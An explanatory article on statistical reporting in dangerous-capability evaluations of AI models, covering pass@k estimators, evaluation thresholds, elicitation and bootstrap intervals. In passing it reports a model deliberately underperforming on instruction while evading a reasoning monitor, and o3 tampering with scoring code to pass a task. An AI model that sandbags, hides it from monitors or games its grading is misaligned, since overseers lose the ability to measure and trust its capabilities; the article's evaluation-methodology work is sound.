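# Statistical reporting in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models: pass@k scores, bootstrap intervals and sample counts

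## What a dangerous-capability score is and what it is used to decide

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, work that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, or the acceleration of AI research. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking each answer, so the result is a percentage. Evaluators also use slower methods, such as red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand, and uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

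Developers run these tests on their own models before release, and often invite outsiders to run more. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, traces the practice to promises companies have made in their safety policies and to the White House, and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2025) gave outside groups early access to its o3 and o4-mini models, including METR, a nonprofit that tests how much models can do on their own; the security company Pattern Labs; and government institutes in the United States and Britain. Developers publish the results with the model in a report called a system card, which some companies call a model card or model report.

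### From a score to a decision

OpenAI's procedure illustrates what a score is used for. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of danger, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model is at High if it meaningfully helps novices, people with only a basic technical background, make a known biological or chemical threat. It is at Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without a human when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at High, and also during development if the model is at Critical.

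Testing directly whether a model helps novices make a weapon would be irresponsible, so OpenAI tests proxies, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. For each proxy, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score at which it treats the capability as possibly present. Staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders from several departments. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability level, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The scores do not determine this finding automatically, because the group also weighs the quality of the tests. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

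OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent example. One of its biology tests has 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, from the nonprofit SecureBio. Among 36 expert virologists recruited by SecureBio, the 78th percentile score was 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31% as an estimate of the 80th percentile and used it as the threshold. Astra scored 55.78%. It passed the thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level, though it passed one of them only after OpenAI counted refused questions as successes. OpenAI treats the model as High.

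Four other biology tests are used to assess the Critical level, and their thresholds depend more on judgement. For three of them, OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that the threshold was difficult to set. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

Showing that a model has not reached a capability level requires a different kind of evidence from showing that it has, because of how evaluations produce scores.

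### One question, ten attempts

A question is one item of a test, whether a written problem, a hacking challenge or a long task. An attempt is one independent run of the model on one question. Q is the number of questions in the test, n is the number of attempts per question, and c is the number of those attempts that succeed.

Suppose one question gives the model a practice web server with a secret string that can be reached through a flaw in the login page. The model gets a command line and may issue up to forty commands. It succeeds if it reports the string. The tester runs the question ten times, resetting the machine between runs, so n is 10.

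On the first attempt, the model reads the source of the login page, finds a field that the server doesn't check, and gets the string after fifteen commands. On the second, it starts by trying common passwords and runs out of commands. On another attempt, it finds the right field but makes a typing mistake, treats the error message as proof that the field is safe, and moves on. Six of the ten attempts succeed, so c is 6.

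The model was the same in both runs. A language model produces its output one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If early draws lead one run to read the source and the other to try some passwords, the model receives different output in each, and the runs differ more with every command.

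So the model solves this question with some probability, rather than always or never, and six successes in ten attempts give a rough estimate of that probability. A model with a true success rate of 50% would produce exactly six successes in about a fifth of such sets of ten. A tester who made only one attempt would have recorded either 0% or 100%.

A common headline figure is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the questions. If the invented test had two more questions, one that the model solved in all ten attempts and one that it never solved, pass@1 would be about 53%. The tester could also count the questions the model solved at least once, two out of three, and report 67%. The gap can be wider in practice. When the security company Irregular tested Astra, the model solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was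 59%. OpenAI reported both numbers. Which number matters depends on whether an attacker can try again, so some developers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the questions.

### Luck in the attempts and luck in the questions

Another ten runs at the login page might give five successes, or eight. More runs reduce the effect of chance. After a thousand, the tester would know the success rate on that question to within a few percentage points.

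The tester would still know nothing about how the model does on other servers. The questions in a test stand for a much larger set of possible tasks, and a different selection could have given a quite different score. For example, OpenAI built one of the cybersecurity tests in the Astra card from 22 pieces of software: five runtimes, which execute programs, fourteen parsers, which read files, and three proxies, which filter outgoing traffic. Astra broke into four of the runtimes, five of the parsers and one proxy, for a score of 45.5%. If OpenAI had chosen fourteen runtimes and five parsers instead, and Astra had succeeded at the same rate within each kind, the same model would have scored about 64%. Test questions are not chosen at random, so the selection reflects both judgement and luck, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot separate the two.

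In the o3 card, OpenAI warns that an uncertainty estimate for a very small test can be too low if it accounts for randomness across repeated attempts at the same problems but not for variation between problems.

The choice of questions nearly always matters for a decision about a model's level, because the High and Critical levels concern what a model could do for novices or attackers in general, on tasks that are not in the test. It does not matter for a claim about only those 22 pieces of software.

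### When the setup holds the model back

Elicitation is everything a tester does to bring out a model's full ability: writing prompts, providing tools and the software that lets the model act as an agent, setting how much text it may produce, and sometimes training it further. Poor elicitation lowers the score on every run.

In the login-page example, if the tester allowed ten commands instead of forty, every attempt would fail, because the shortest route to the string takes fifteen. The model solved the same question six times in ten under the old limit, so the new result would be wrong about the model, even though a hundred failures in a hundred attempts would look unusually reliable. Running more attempts or adding more questions would not reveal the mistake, because the same limit would apply to all of them.

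OpenAI states in its framework that it tries to approximate what an attacker could get from the model by using the strongest settings, the best agent software available at the time and a version of the model that rarely refuses. For o3, OpenAI reports that it tried several methods, including custom training to produce a "helpful-only" model, which answers even unsafe requests. These precautions are sensible, but they cannot cover a prompt or tool that nobody has thought of yet.

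A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to evade detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it had deliberately gotten wrong. Because Astra was following instructions, the test doesn't show whether it would do this unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably detect covert underperformance if the model attempted it.

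Faults in a setup can also raise the score. Astra got full marks on a test of exploiting known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the result is too high because some of the flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from memory, and used that to get credit. When a score is low, though, the faults that lower it matter most. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of model reports often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation, or safeguards that the testers had not tried hard enough to get around.

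### Why the direction of error matters

One good demonstration can be enough to show that a capability is present. OpenAI set Astra to work on a widely used browser in a laboratory, where experts supervised but gave no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the production protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. Better prompts might have made Astra faster, but the finding would still be true. OpenAI judged Astra Critical in cybersecurity partly on evidence of this kind.

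Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one. The developer needs an upper limit on the model's ability, meaning some reason to believe that a skilled attacker with more time and better tools would not get much further than the testers did. A test supplies only a lower limit, because it shows that the model can do at least this well under the setup tested.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that "evaluations represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", and added that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different agent software could bring out behaviour that neither it nor its outside testers had observed. The September 2026 card for Astra has nearly the same sentence. Yet in these cards OpenAI also determined that o3 did not reach High in any of the three fields, and that Astra reached neither Critical in biology nor High in AI self-improvement.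 This tension comes from the framework, where OpenAI describes any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A page later, OpenAI allows the Safety Advisory Group to conclude from scores under the indicative thresholds that a model does not have High capability.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the whole point of testing is to find an upper bound. It proposes that developers add a safety buffer to the score before comparing it with the threshold. The buffer would be a cautious estimate of how much better elicitation or better tests would raise the score. The post faults OpenAI for not mentioning such a buffer.

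OpenAI partly addresses this. Its framework says that it takes the uncertainty into account, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence. In the Astra card, OpenAI also counts refusals as successes to obtain what it calls a conservative upper bound on performance. That bound adjusts only for refusals, so a question the model got wrong because it lacked a better tool still counts as wrong.

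A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the test is easier than the real task. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish scores that would "rule in" a capability from scores that would "rule out" one, and illustrate the latter with a hypothetical multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below human novices very likely lacks the more demanding skill. OpenAI reasons similarly about one of its Critical-level tests, in which the model predicts how mutations change the behaviour of a human protein. Because this task is more constrained than designing something new, OpenAI believes a low score may indicate limited capability at the Critical level. This reasoning is sound if the setup gave the model a fair chance, but the easier the test, the weaker the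 evidence a high score provides that the model has the capability.

The closer a score is to the threshold, the more the conclusion depends on the test setup. On the protein test, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, which leaves some room for error. Another Critical-level test has the model rank altered versions of a virus shell by how well they will package, with 1 for a perfect ordering. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Treating that result as a sign that the capability is absent means assuming that no better prompt, better tool or longer run would have added another 0.072. The score provides no evidence about whether that assumption is true.

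## Computing pass@1 and pass@k, and choosing how many attempts count

Pass@k comes from research on models that write code. Testers can run each candidate program on test cases within seconds, so they can usefully generate many candidates and keep one that works. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) studied a system that turned line-by-line descriptions of C++ programs into code. The system could compile candidates and try them on public test cases, up to a fixed budget of B trials. It then submitted one final program, which the researchers also checked on hidden test cases. They called the share of programs it got right the "success rate at B". The success rate was 44.7% with a budget of 100 trials, compared with about 25% for the system's first guess.

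In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. They wrote 164 short Python problems, each with about eight automatic checks, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts passed its checks. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

Kulal's system had to choose its final program without seeing the hidden tests, whereas Chen and colleagues used the same checks to pick the winning attempt and decide the score. Chen's method in effect assumes that the user can always tell when an attempt has worked, an assumption that matters for dangerous capabilities.

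### Deriving the estimator

Suppose a single attempt at a question succeeds with probability p. If attempts are independent, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from results.

A simple way to estimate pass@k is to make exactly k attempts at each question and record whether any succeeded. This is right on average but very noisy, because each question contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success.

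Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n, k) possible groups. If c attempts succeeded, n − c failed, and C(n − c, k) of the groups contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The tester computes pass@k for each question and averages the results. With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the ordinary success rate. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group of k attempts contains a success and the question scores 1.

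The estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole test its average equals the true pass@k. Each group of k attempts is itself a set of k independent attempts, so it fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over many such groups leaves that expected value unchanged, even though the groups overlap. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing with algebra. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of all-failure groups is

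Σ [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i)

where i runs from 0 to n − k. Since C(n, i) · C(n − i, k) / C(n, k) equals C(n − k, i), the sum becomes

(1 − p)^k · Σ C(n − k, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − k − i)

The remaining terms are the probabilities of each possible number of successes in n − k attempts, so they add up to 1, which leaves (1 − p)^k.

Computing the formula directly can cause numerical problems because the binomial coefficients get very large. C(200, 100), for example, has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues published a short script that multiplies fractions instead. The share of all-failure groups equals (1 − k/n) · (1 − k/(n − 1)) · …, with one factor for each success.

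OpenAI's hacking tests of o3 used n = 16 and k = 12. If one of the 16 attempts succeeds, a random group of 12 misses it only when it is among the four left out. The chance of that is 4/16, so the question scores 0.75. If two attempts succeed, the group misses both with probability 4/16 × 3/15 = 0.05, so the question scores 0.95.

### Why the shortcut comes out too low

It is tempting to skip all this, put the observed success rate into the first formula and report 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. For n = 16 and k = 12 the results are quite different:

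| Successes in 16 attempts | Unbiased estimator | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.99 |

The shortcut is equivalent to drawing twelve times from the sixteen attempts and putting each one back before the next draw. The same failure can then be drawn several times, which makes missing a success more likely. If only one of the sixteen attempts succeeded, twelve draws with replacement miss it 46% of the time, whereas twelve different attempts miss it 25% of the time.

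The shortcut is biased because its estimates are too low on average. A lower number on one question wouldn't prove this, since an estimator can be low in one case and high in another. The function (1 − x)^k curves upwards for k of 2 or more, so chance variation in c/n raises the average estimated probability of failing every time. For k = 2, the shortfall is exactly p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true success rate. If p is 50% and n is 2, the shortcut averages 62.5%, while the true pass@2 is 75%.

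The shortfall shrinks as n grows, but Chen and colleagues found that it doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. They also point out that results can look better simply because the tester took more samples. If two developers tested the same model, one with 20 attempts and the other with 200, the second would publish a higher pass@10 score. In a dangerous-capability test, the shortfall makes the model look safer than it is.

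### Noise when k is close to n

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the table, a question can only score 0, 0.75, 0.95 or something close to 1. Suppose the model succeeds on 5% of attempts at a question, so that its true pass@12 is 46%. There is a 44% chance that all 16 attempts fail and the question scores 0. Otherwise it scores at least 0.75. The scores would average 46% over many repetitions of the test, but no single test would give a score near that. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from their average, is 41 percentage points with 16 attempts and would be 11 with 200.

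Averaging over 100 questions like this one reduces the noise from 41 points to about 4, but averaging over ten reduces it only to about 13.

One success in n attempts, even a lucky one, gives a pass@k score of k/n. OpenAI also tested o3 on two simulated networks, which it calls a cyber range. It ran the harder one 30 times in each configuration and the easier one 16 times, and used pass@12 for both when the model had no help or only hints. A single success would have scored 40% on the harder network and 75% on the easier one. This did not affect the results, because o3 solved neither network without being given part of the solution code. A tester who wants a stable pass@12 on a small test still needs several times twelve attempts per question.

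Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that testers should stop using pass@k to compare models, partly because of this noise. They propose a Bayesian method that starts by assuming every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely on each question, then updates on the attempts. After c successes in n attempts, the estimated success rate is (c + 1)/(n + 2). The login-page question from the previous section, with six successes in ten, gets 58%, and a question with no successes in ten gets 8% rather than 0. The model's score is the average of these estimates over all the questions.

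The method also calculates uncertainty directly from a formula. In the invented three-question test, where the model succeeded on ten, six and none of its ten attempts at the respective questions, the score is 53% with a standard deviation of about 6 points. This standard deviation covers only chance variation in the attempts. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring one model better than another when their intervals overlap.

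For tests with right-or-wrong answers, Hariri and colleagues prove that their method ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, which is pass@1, so in practice they recommend pass@1 with an interval for these tests. The method also handles partial credit and can start from the results of an earlier version of a model.

Hariri and colleagues tested their method first on simulated models, each a set of 30 biased coins with known success rates, and then on real models that made 80 attempts at each question from four mathematics competitions. They measured how many attempts it took for the ranking of eleven models to settle into the order given by all 80. On one competition this took about 44 attempts with their method and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On another it took 27 and 49. On a third, the AIME 2025, they write in the text that the ranking never settled within 80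 attempts, although a figure caption lists it as settling under their method.

The simulations also show that telling similar models apart takes many attempts. Two sets of coins had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. The method ranked them correctly 84% of the time after 80 attempts per question, and it needed about 200 attempts to reach 95%.

This is good evidence against using pass@k on leaderboards when attempts are scarce, but weaker evidence against using it in dangerous-capability tests. The reference ranking of the real models was based on average accuracy over 80 attempts, so the experiment measured how quickly pass@k reproduces a ranking by pass@1. Pass@1 would be expected to do that faster. A developer may instead want to know whether an attacker with twelve attempts would succeed at least once, which is a different quantity from average accuracy.

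### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

A model with a pass@1 of 50% might have a 50% chance of solving each question on any given attempt. Its pass@4 would then be 1 − (1/2)^4, or 94%. Another model with the same pass@1 might always solve half the questions and never solve the rest. Its pass@4 and pass@1,000 would both be 50%. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, pass@4 would be 80%.

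These examples show the two ends of the possible range. For any set of questions, pass@k is at least pass@1 and at most 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k, and it reaches the upper limit only if all the questions are equally hard for the model. Putting a whole test's pass@1 into that formula therefore gives the highest possible pass@k, which is usually too high. The shortcut in the previous part underestimates pass@k because it applies the formula to noisy results on each question separately.

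Real questions vary widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues print three of their problems, which Codex solved on 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts, an average of 36%. If every problem had a 36% success rate, pass@10 would be 99%. With the actual rates it is 63%, because even ten attempts rarely solve the third problem.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for deciding which words a diffusion language model settles first, keeping the model and the questions the same. This kind of model fills in the words of an answer in a flexible order. On a set of mathematics problems, two of the rules had the same pass@1 of 52.8%, but their pass@k scores were 87.5% and 85.1%. A third rule had a pass@1 of only 39.3% but a pass@k of 83.8%. Fang and colleagues argue that always settling the words the model is most confident about first produces better single answers,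 but the answers resemble each other, so repeating the attempt adds less.

Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A tester who chooses settings to maximise pass@1 and then reports pass@100 may therefore underestimate what the model can do over many attempts.

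### Scores that resemble pass@k

Several other scores summarise repeated attempts, and reports don't always distinguish between them. In a hypothetical example, a model takes a five-question test five times. It answers the first question correctly in all five runs, the second in four, the third in two, the fourth in one and the last in none. Its best single run has three correct answers. Whenever it gets a particular question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer.

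| Measure | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Success on all k attempts (k = 5) | The question is right every time | 20% |
| Majority answer | The most common answer is right | 40% |
| pass@1 | Average over all attempts | 48% |
| Best-run score | Correct answers in the best complete run | 60% |
| pass@5 | The question is right at least once | 80% |

All five numbers describe the same 25 attempts. The best-run score cannot exceed pass@k computed from the same k runs, because every question solved in the best run counts as solved at least once. The two scores differ widely on large tests. If a model has an independent 50% chance of solving each of 100 questions in each of four runs, its best run will typically score about 55%, while pass@4 is 94%.

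On tests with partial credit, the tester can also pool credit over attempts. Suppose a task has five steps worth one point each. If the first attempt completes steps one and two, and the second completes only step three, the pooled score is three points even though no attempt earned more than two. ExploitBench, one of the cybersecurity tests in the Astra card, pools credit over five attempts. A pooled score is reasonable if an attacker could save the result of one attempt and build on it in the next. If the steps have to happen in a single session, pooling credits the model with an attack it never carried out.

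The o3 card leaves one of its measures unclear. For each hacking challenge, OpenAI made 16 attempts and recorded the "pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts", a rollout being an attempt. The simplest reading is that OpenAI applied the unbiased estimator to all 16. OpenAI may instead have kept the best 12 attempts for each challenge. Any challenge solved at least once would then count as fully solved, making the result a pass@16 score. Or OpenAI may have made several sets of 16 attempts, perhaps with different prompts or tools, and reported the set with the highest score.

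OpenAI reports that o3 completed 89% of high-school challenges, 68% of college-level ones and 59% of professional ones. If OpenAI kept the best twelve attempts, the unbiased estimator would have given between 44% and 59% on the professional challenges. The low end applies only if o3 solved each professional challenge it completed exactly once, so the estimate would probably be higher than 44%. If OpenAI chose among several sets of attempts, there is no way to work out the effect, because some of the best set's advantage would be luck.

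The Astra card has a similar problem with SRE-Bench. OpenAI reports a pass@4 of 99.2% for Astra and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and describes the measure as the maximum accuracy of any trial. This is pass@4 if the maximum is taken for each question separately, but a best-run score if it is taken across complete runs of the test. The second reading would make Astra's result more impressive, because the model would have answered nearly every question correctly in a single run.

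If the figures are pass@4, a reader can bound the unreported pass@1 by working backwards from the earlier formula. Astra's pass@1 must be at least 70%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's must be between 25% and 68.7%. The gap on single attempts could therefore be much larger or much smaller than the published gap of about 30 points.

Reporting two measures side by side avoids much of this. OpenAI did so for CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of attack scenarios, where Astra's nine out of ten reflects repeated attempts and its 59% reflects a single attempt. Pattern Labs also gave both kinds of number for o3, but in a form that is harder to use. It reported average success rates by type of challenge (51% for evading detection, 29% for simulated network attacks and 29% for finding and exploiting flaws) and counts of solved challenges by difficulty (16 of 19 easy, 7 of 13 medium and none of the 4 hard). The counts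 add up to 23 of 36, or 64%. If both sets of figures cover the same challenges, o3's overall average was at most 51%, so "solved" probably means solved at least once.

### Matching k to the attacker

A developer who reports pass@12 assumes that an attacker can make twelve attempts and will recognise one that works. This is sometimes realistic. Someone looking for a flaw in a widely used program can install a copy, run the model against it hundreds of times and ignore the failures. A successful attack gives them control of the machine, so they know it worked. Twelve attempts may even be too few here, because the only limit is the cost of each attempt.

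Pass@k is less realistic for an attack on a live network. A failed attempt can alert the defenders, who may then fix the flaw or cut off access. If one failure ends the operation, pass@1 is the relevant measure. If the attacker has to break into several similar systems without failing once, the rate of success on all k attempts is a better measure. For the challenges on evading detection, o3's average success rate of 51% is therefore more informative than a count of challenges solved at least once.

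For laboratory work, the choice of k depends partly on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. A novice whose experiment has failed could ask a model for the cause twelve times and receive several different answers. If one of them is right, pass@12 counts the question as solved. But the novice still has to pick an answer, and testing each one could take weeks and use up materials. For the novice, pass@1 or the accuracy of the majority answer better describes how much the model helps. An experienced scientist might recognise the right explanation on sight, which would make pass@k more appropriate. In OpenAI's framework, the High level in biology concerns novices and the Critical level partly concerns experts, so the same test could call for a different k at each level.

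Chen and colleagues measured how much the benefit of repeated attempts depends on being able to recognize a correct answer. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 77.5% when automatic checks picked the answer, but only 44.5% when the researchers picked the attempt with the highest average word probability, in effect the one the model was most confident in. Without a way to check the answers, the model therefore kept only about a sixth of the gain from 100 attempts.

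That result comes from one 2021 model, tested on short programming problems with a crude method of selecting answers. Newer models may be better at judging their own answers, and an attacker could ask a second model or an expert. Still, the result shows that pass@k can greatly overstate how much a model helps someone who can't check its answers.

Large values of k also magnify marking errors. If the marking wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, a question that the model can never solve has a pass@100 of 63%. Models sometimes cause such errors by tampering with the scoring code. METR found that o3 had done this successfully in 5 of 24 runs of a task that asked it to make a program run faster. METR scored those runs as zero, but a tester who marked them as successes would get a pass@1 of 21% from tampering alone, and a pass@12 of 98% using the unbiased estimator.

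Pass@k can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve, because it assumes independent attempts, where nothing learned from a failure carries over to the next try. Kulal and colleagues built a system that did learn from failures. When a program didn't compile, one version of their method used the error message to guess which line was at fault, and became less likely to use that line again. This reduced the number of trials needed for 15.5% of the programs, by a median of 42%. A person who reads the failed attempts and changes the prompt may gain more or less than this, but their success rate over twelve tries could exceed a pass@12 calculated from independent attempts.

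### Predicting pass@k for large k

An attacker who can easily check results may make thousands of attempts, far more than a tester can usually run. The unbiased estimator of pass@k requires at least k attempts per question, so it can't be used when k is larger than the number of attempts the tester ran.

Rare successes make pass@1,000 hard to predict from a small number of attempts. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average, its pass@10 on that question is 1% and its pass@1,000 is 63%. In a test with 50 attempts, the model will most likely never solve the question, so it will look the same as one the model can't solve at all. To predict pass@1,000, the tester has to infer from the rest of the test how many such questions there are.

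Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@𝑘 Scaling in Large Language Models*, do this by assuming that the success rates across the questions follow a beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They find the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely, and then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the resulting curve. The average chance that all k attempts fail is a product of k fractions:

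α and β given, multiply (β + j) / (α + β + j) for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

If α and β are both 1, every success rate is equally common and the product is 1/(k + 1). The earlier figure of 80% for pass@4 is 1 − 1/5.

Fitting the curve to the whole test matters a lot here. Hariri and colleagues start by assuming that every success rate is equally likely. Under that assumption, a question with no successes in 16 attempts would still have an expected pass@12 of 41%. That is much too high if the model also fails on nearly all the similar questions, and a fitted curve would lower it.

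Kazdan and colleagues also divide the attempts unevenly between questions. They always make the next attempt on the question with the fewest successes so far, and break ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they prove that the ideal number of attempts at a question is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)), where p is the model's chance of solving it in one attempt. This is largest when p = 1/(2k), so the most useful questions for predicting pass@100 are those that the model solves about once in 200 attempts. Further attempts at easy questions barely improve the prediction.

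Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems, drawn from coding contests, mathematics problems and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They gave the method at most 10,000 attempts in total, or about 50 to 100 per problem, and used it to predict pass@k for k up to 10,000. Its predictions were more accurate than those of two older methods. One fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales and often predicted success rates above 100%. The other also fits a beta curve but first sorts the observed success rates into bins, and its predictions for large k were consistently too low. Kazdan and colleagues concede that on the real data they couldn't easily separate the benefit of concentrating on hard questions from the benefit of the better fit. The clearest evidence for it comes from simulations.

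A beta distribution assumes that no group of questions has a success rate of exactly zero, so the predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. A fitted curve would predict eventual success even on the login-page question, which is impossible within its ten-command limit. Overestimating capability is the better error for a safety decision, but the prediction then reflects the assumption more than the data.

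Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, try to avoid repeated attempts on the question. They train a linear probe, a simple statistical model, on the language model's internal activity to predict how often the language model would answer a given question correctly, and calculate pass@k from that probability. On 500 mathematics problems and three models, the probe's typical error for a single question was between 15 and 22 percentage points at pass@1 and between 5 and 12 points at pass@64. The error may be smaller at pass@64 partly because the models eventually solved most of these problems, which makes pass@64 easier to guess. When Yang and colleagues instead predicted pass@64 from whether one actual attempt was right or wrong, the typical error was between 21 and 39 points.

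The probe needs access to the model's internals, so an outside tester could use it only on models with published weights or with the developer's help. Neither group tested its method on long hacking tasks. A single attempt at such a task can take hours, and a test may have only ten tasks, in which case Kazdan's method would have to estimate the shape of a whole curve from ten success rates.

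## Putting a bootstrap interval around a score

A pass@1 or pass@k score comes from a limited number of attempts on a limited number of questions, so another round of testing would give a different figure. An interval around the score shows roughly how much the figure would vary. Running the whole test thousands of times would measure this variation directly, but that is too expensive. The bootstrap instead estimates it from a single test by repeatedly drawing from that test's results, as if they were the source of all possible results.

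### The procedure

For a 95% interval, the tester does the following:

1. Record every attempt as a success or a failure, and compute the score.
2. Build a new data set of the same size by drawing at random from the recorded results. Put each result back after drawing it, so that some results appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the score of the new data set in exactly the same way as in step 1.
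4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and keep all the scores.
5. Sort the scores and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The lowest and highest scores left are the ends of the interval.

The 95% describes the method, not any single interval. If many testers ran comparable tests and followed these steps, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true value. The percentage that actually do is called the method's coverage. If a nominal 95% method has only 80% coverage, its intervals are too narrow.

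In step 2, the tester can redraw questions, attempts within each question, or both. This choice usually affects the interval far more than the number of repetitions does.

### Three ways to redraw the same results

In an invented example, a model attempts each of 20 test questions four times. It solves eight questions on every attempt, fails eight every time, and solves each of the other four twice. That makes 40 successes in 80 attempts, a pass@1 of 50%.

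Attempt-level resampling keeps the 20 questions and redraws the four attempts within each. Questions the model always solved or never solved keep their scores of 100% or zero, because all their attempts had the same result. Only the four questions with mixed results can change. Each had two successes and two failures, so every draw is equally likely to be a success or a failure. Even if all sixteen draws had the same result, the overall score would move by only ten points. The 95% interval runs from 45% to 55%.

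Question-level resampling draws 20 questions with replacement from the original 20 and keeps each question's four attempts unchanged. One new data set might contain eleven questions that the model always solved, five that it never solved and four that it solved on only some attempts, for a score of 65%. The interval now runs from about 30% to 70%.

The tester can also resample both questions and attempts, drawing the questions first and then redrawing the attempts within each one. In this test the interval is almost the same, about 30% to 70%, and the standard deviation of the redrawn scores rises only from 10.0 to 10.3 points.

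The same 80 results therefore support an interval 10 points wide or one 40 points wide, and both are "95% bootstrap intervals".

### Why the versions differ

Write p_i for the model's true success rate on question i. If the questions are independent draws from a large pool, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard deviation) is

[Var(p_i) + E(p_i(1 − p_i))/n] / Q

Var(p_i) measures how much success rates differ between questions. E(p_i(1 − p_i)) is the chance variation of a single attempt, averaged over the questions. For an individual question, this variation is largest if the model solves it half the time, and zero if the model always or never solves it. Making n attempts per question divides the chance variation by n but leaves the differences between questions unchanged. Using more questions reduces the contribution of both to the variance of the score.

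If the true success rates in the invented test are exactly 100%, 0% and 50%, Var(p_i) is 0.20 and the average chance variation is 0.05. The formula then gives these standard deviations for different sizes of test, with the same mix of questions:

| Questions | Attempts per question | Total attempts | From attempts alone | From attempts and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 5.0 points | 11.2 points |
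| 20 | 4 | 80 | 2.5 points | 10.3 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.5 points | 10.0 points |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 2.5 points | 5.6 points |

Increasing the attempts per question from four to a hundred adds 1,920 runs and barely changes the figure in the last column. Using the original 80 attempts on 80 different questions nearly halves that figure.

Attempt-level resampling captures only the chance variation, and it underestimates that because it uses observed success rates in place of the true ones. On average, this multiplies the estimated variance by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of attempts per task. The bootstrap therefore captures three quarters of the chance variance with four attempts, half with two and none with one. Correcting for this widens the interval in the example slightly, to about 44–56%.

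Resampling only the questions captures both the differences in difficulty between questions and the chance variation in the model's attempts, because the observed scores on the 20 questions already reflect both. If the tester also redraws the attempts, the chance variation is counted twice and the interval is too wide.

Attempt-level resampling can also produce an interval of zero width. With one attempt per question, each question has only one result to draw, so every new data set is identical to the original. A tester who made one attempt at each of 20 questions and saw 10 successes would report 50%, with an interval from 50% to 50%. The same happens with any number of attempts if the attempts at each question all pass or all fail.

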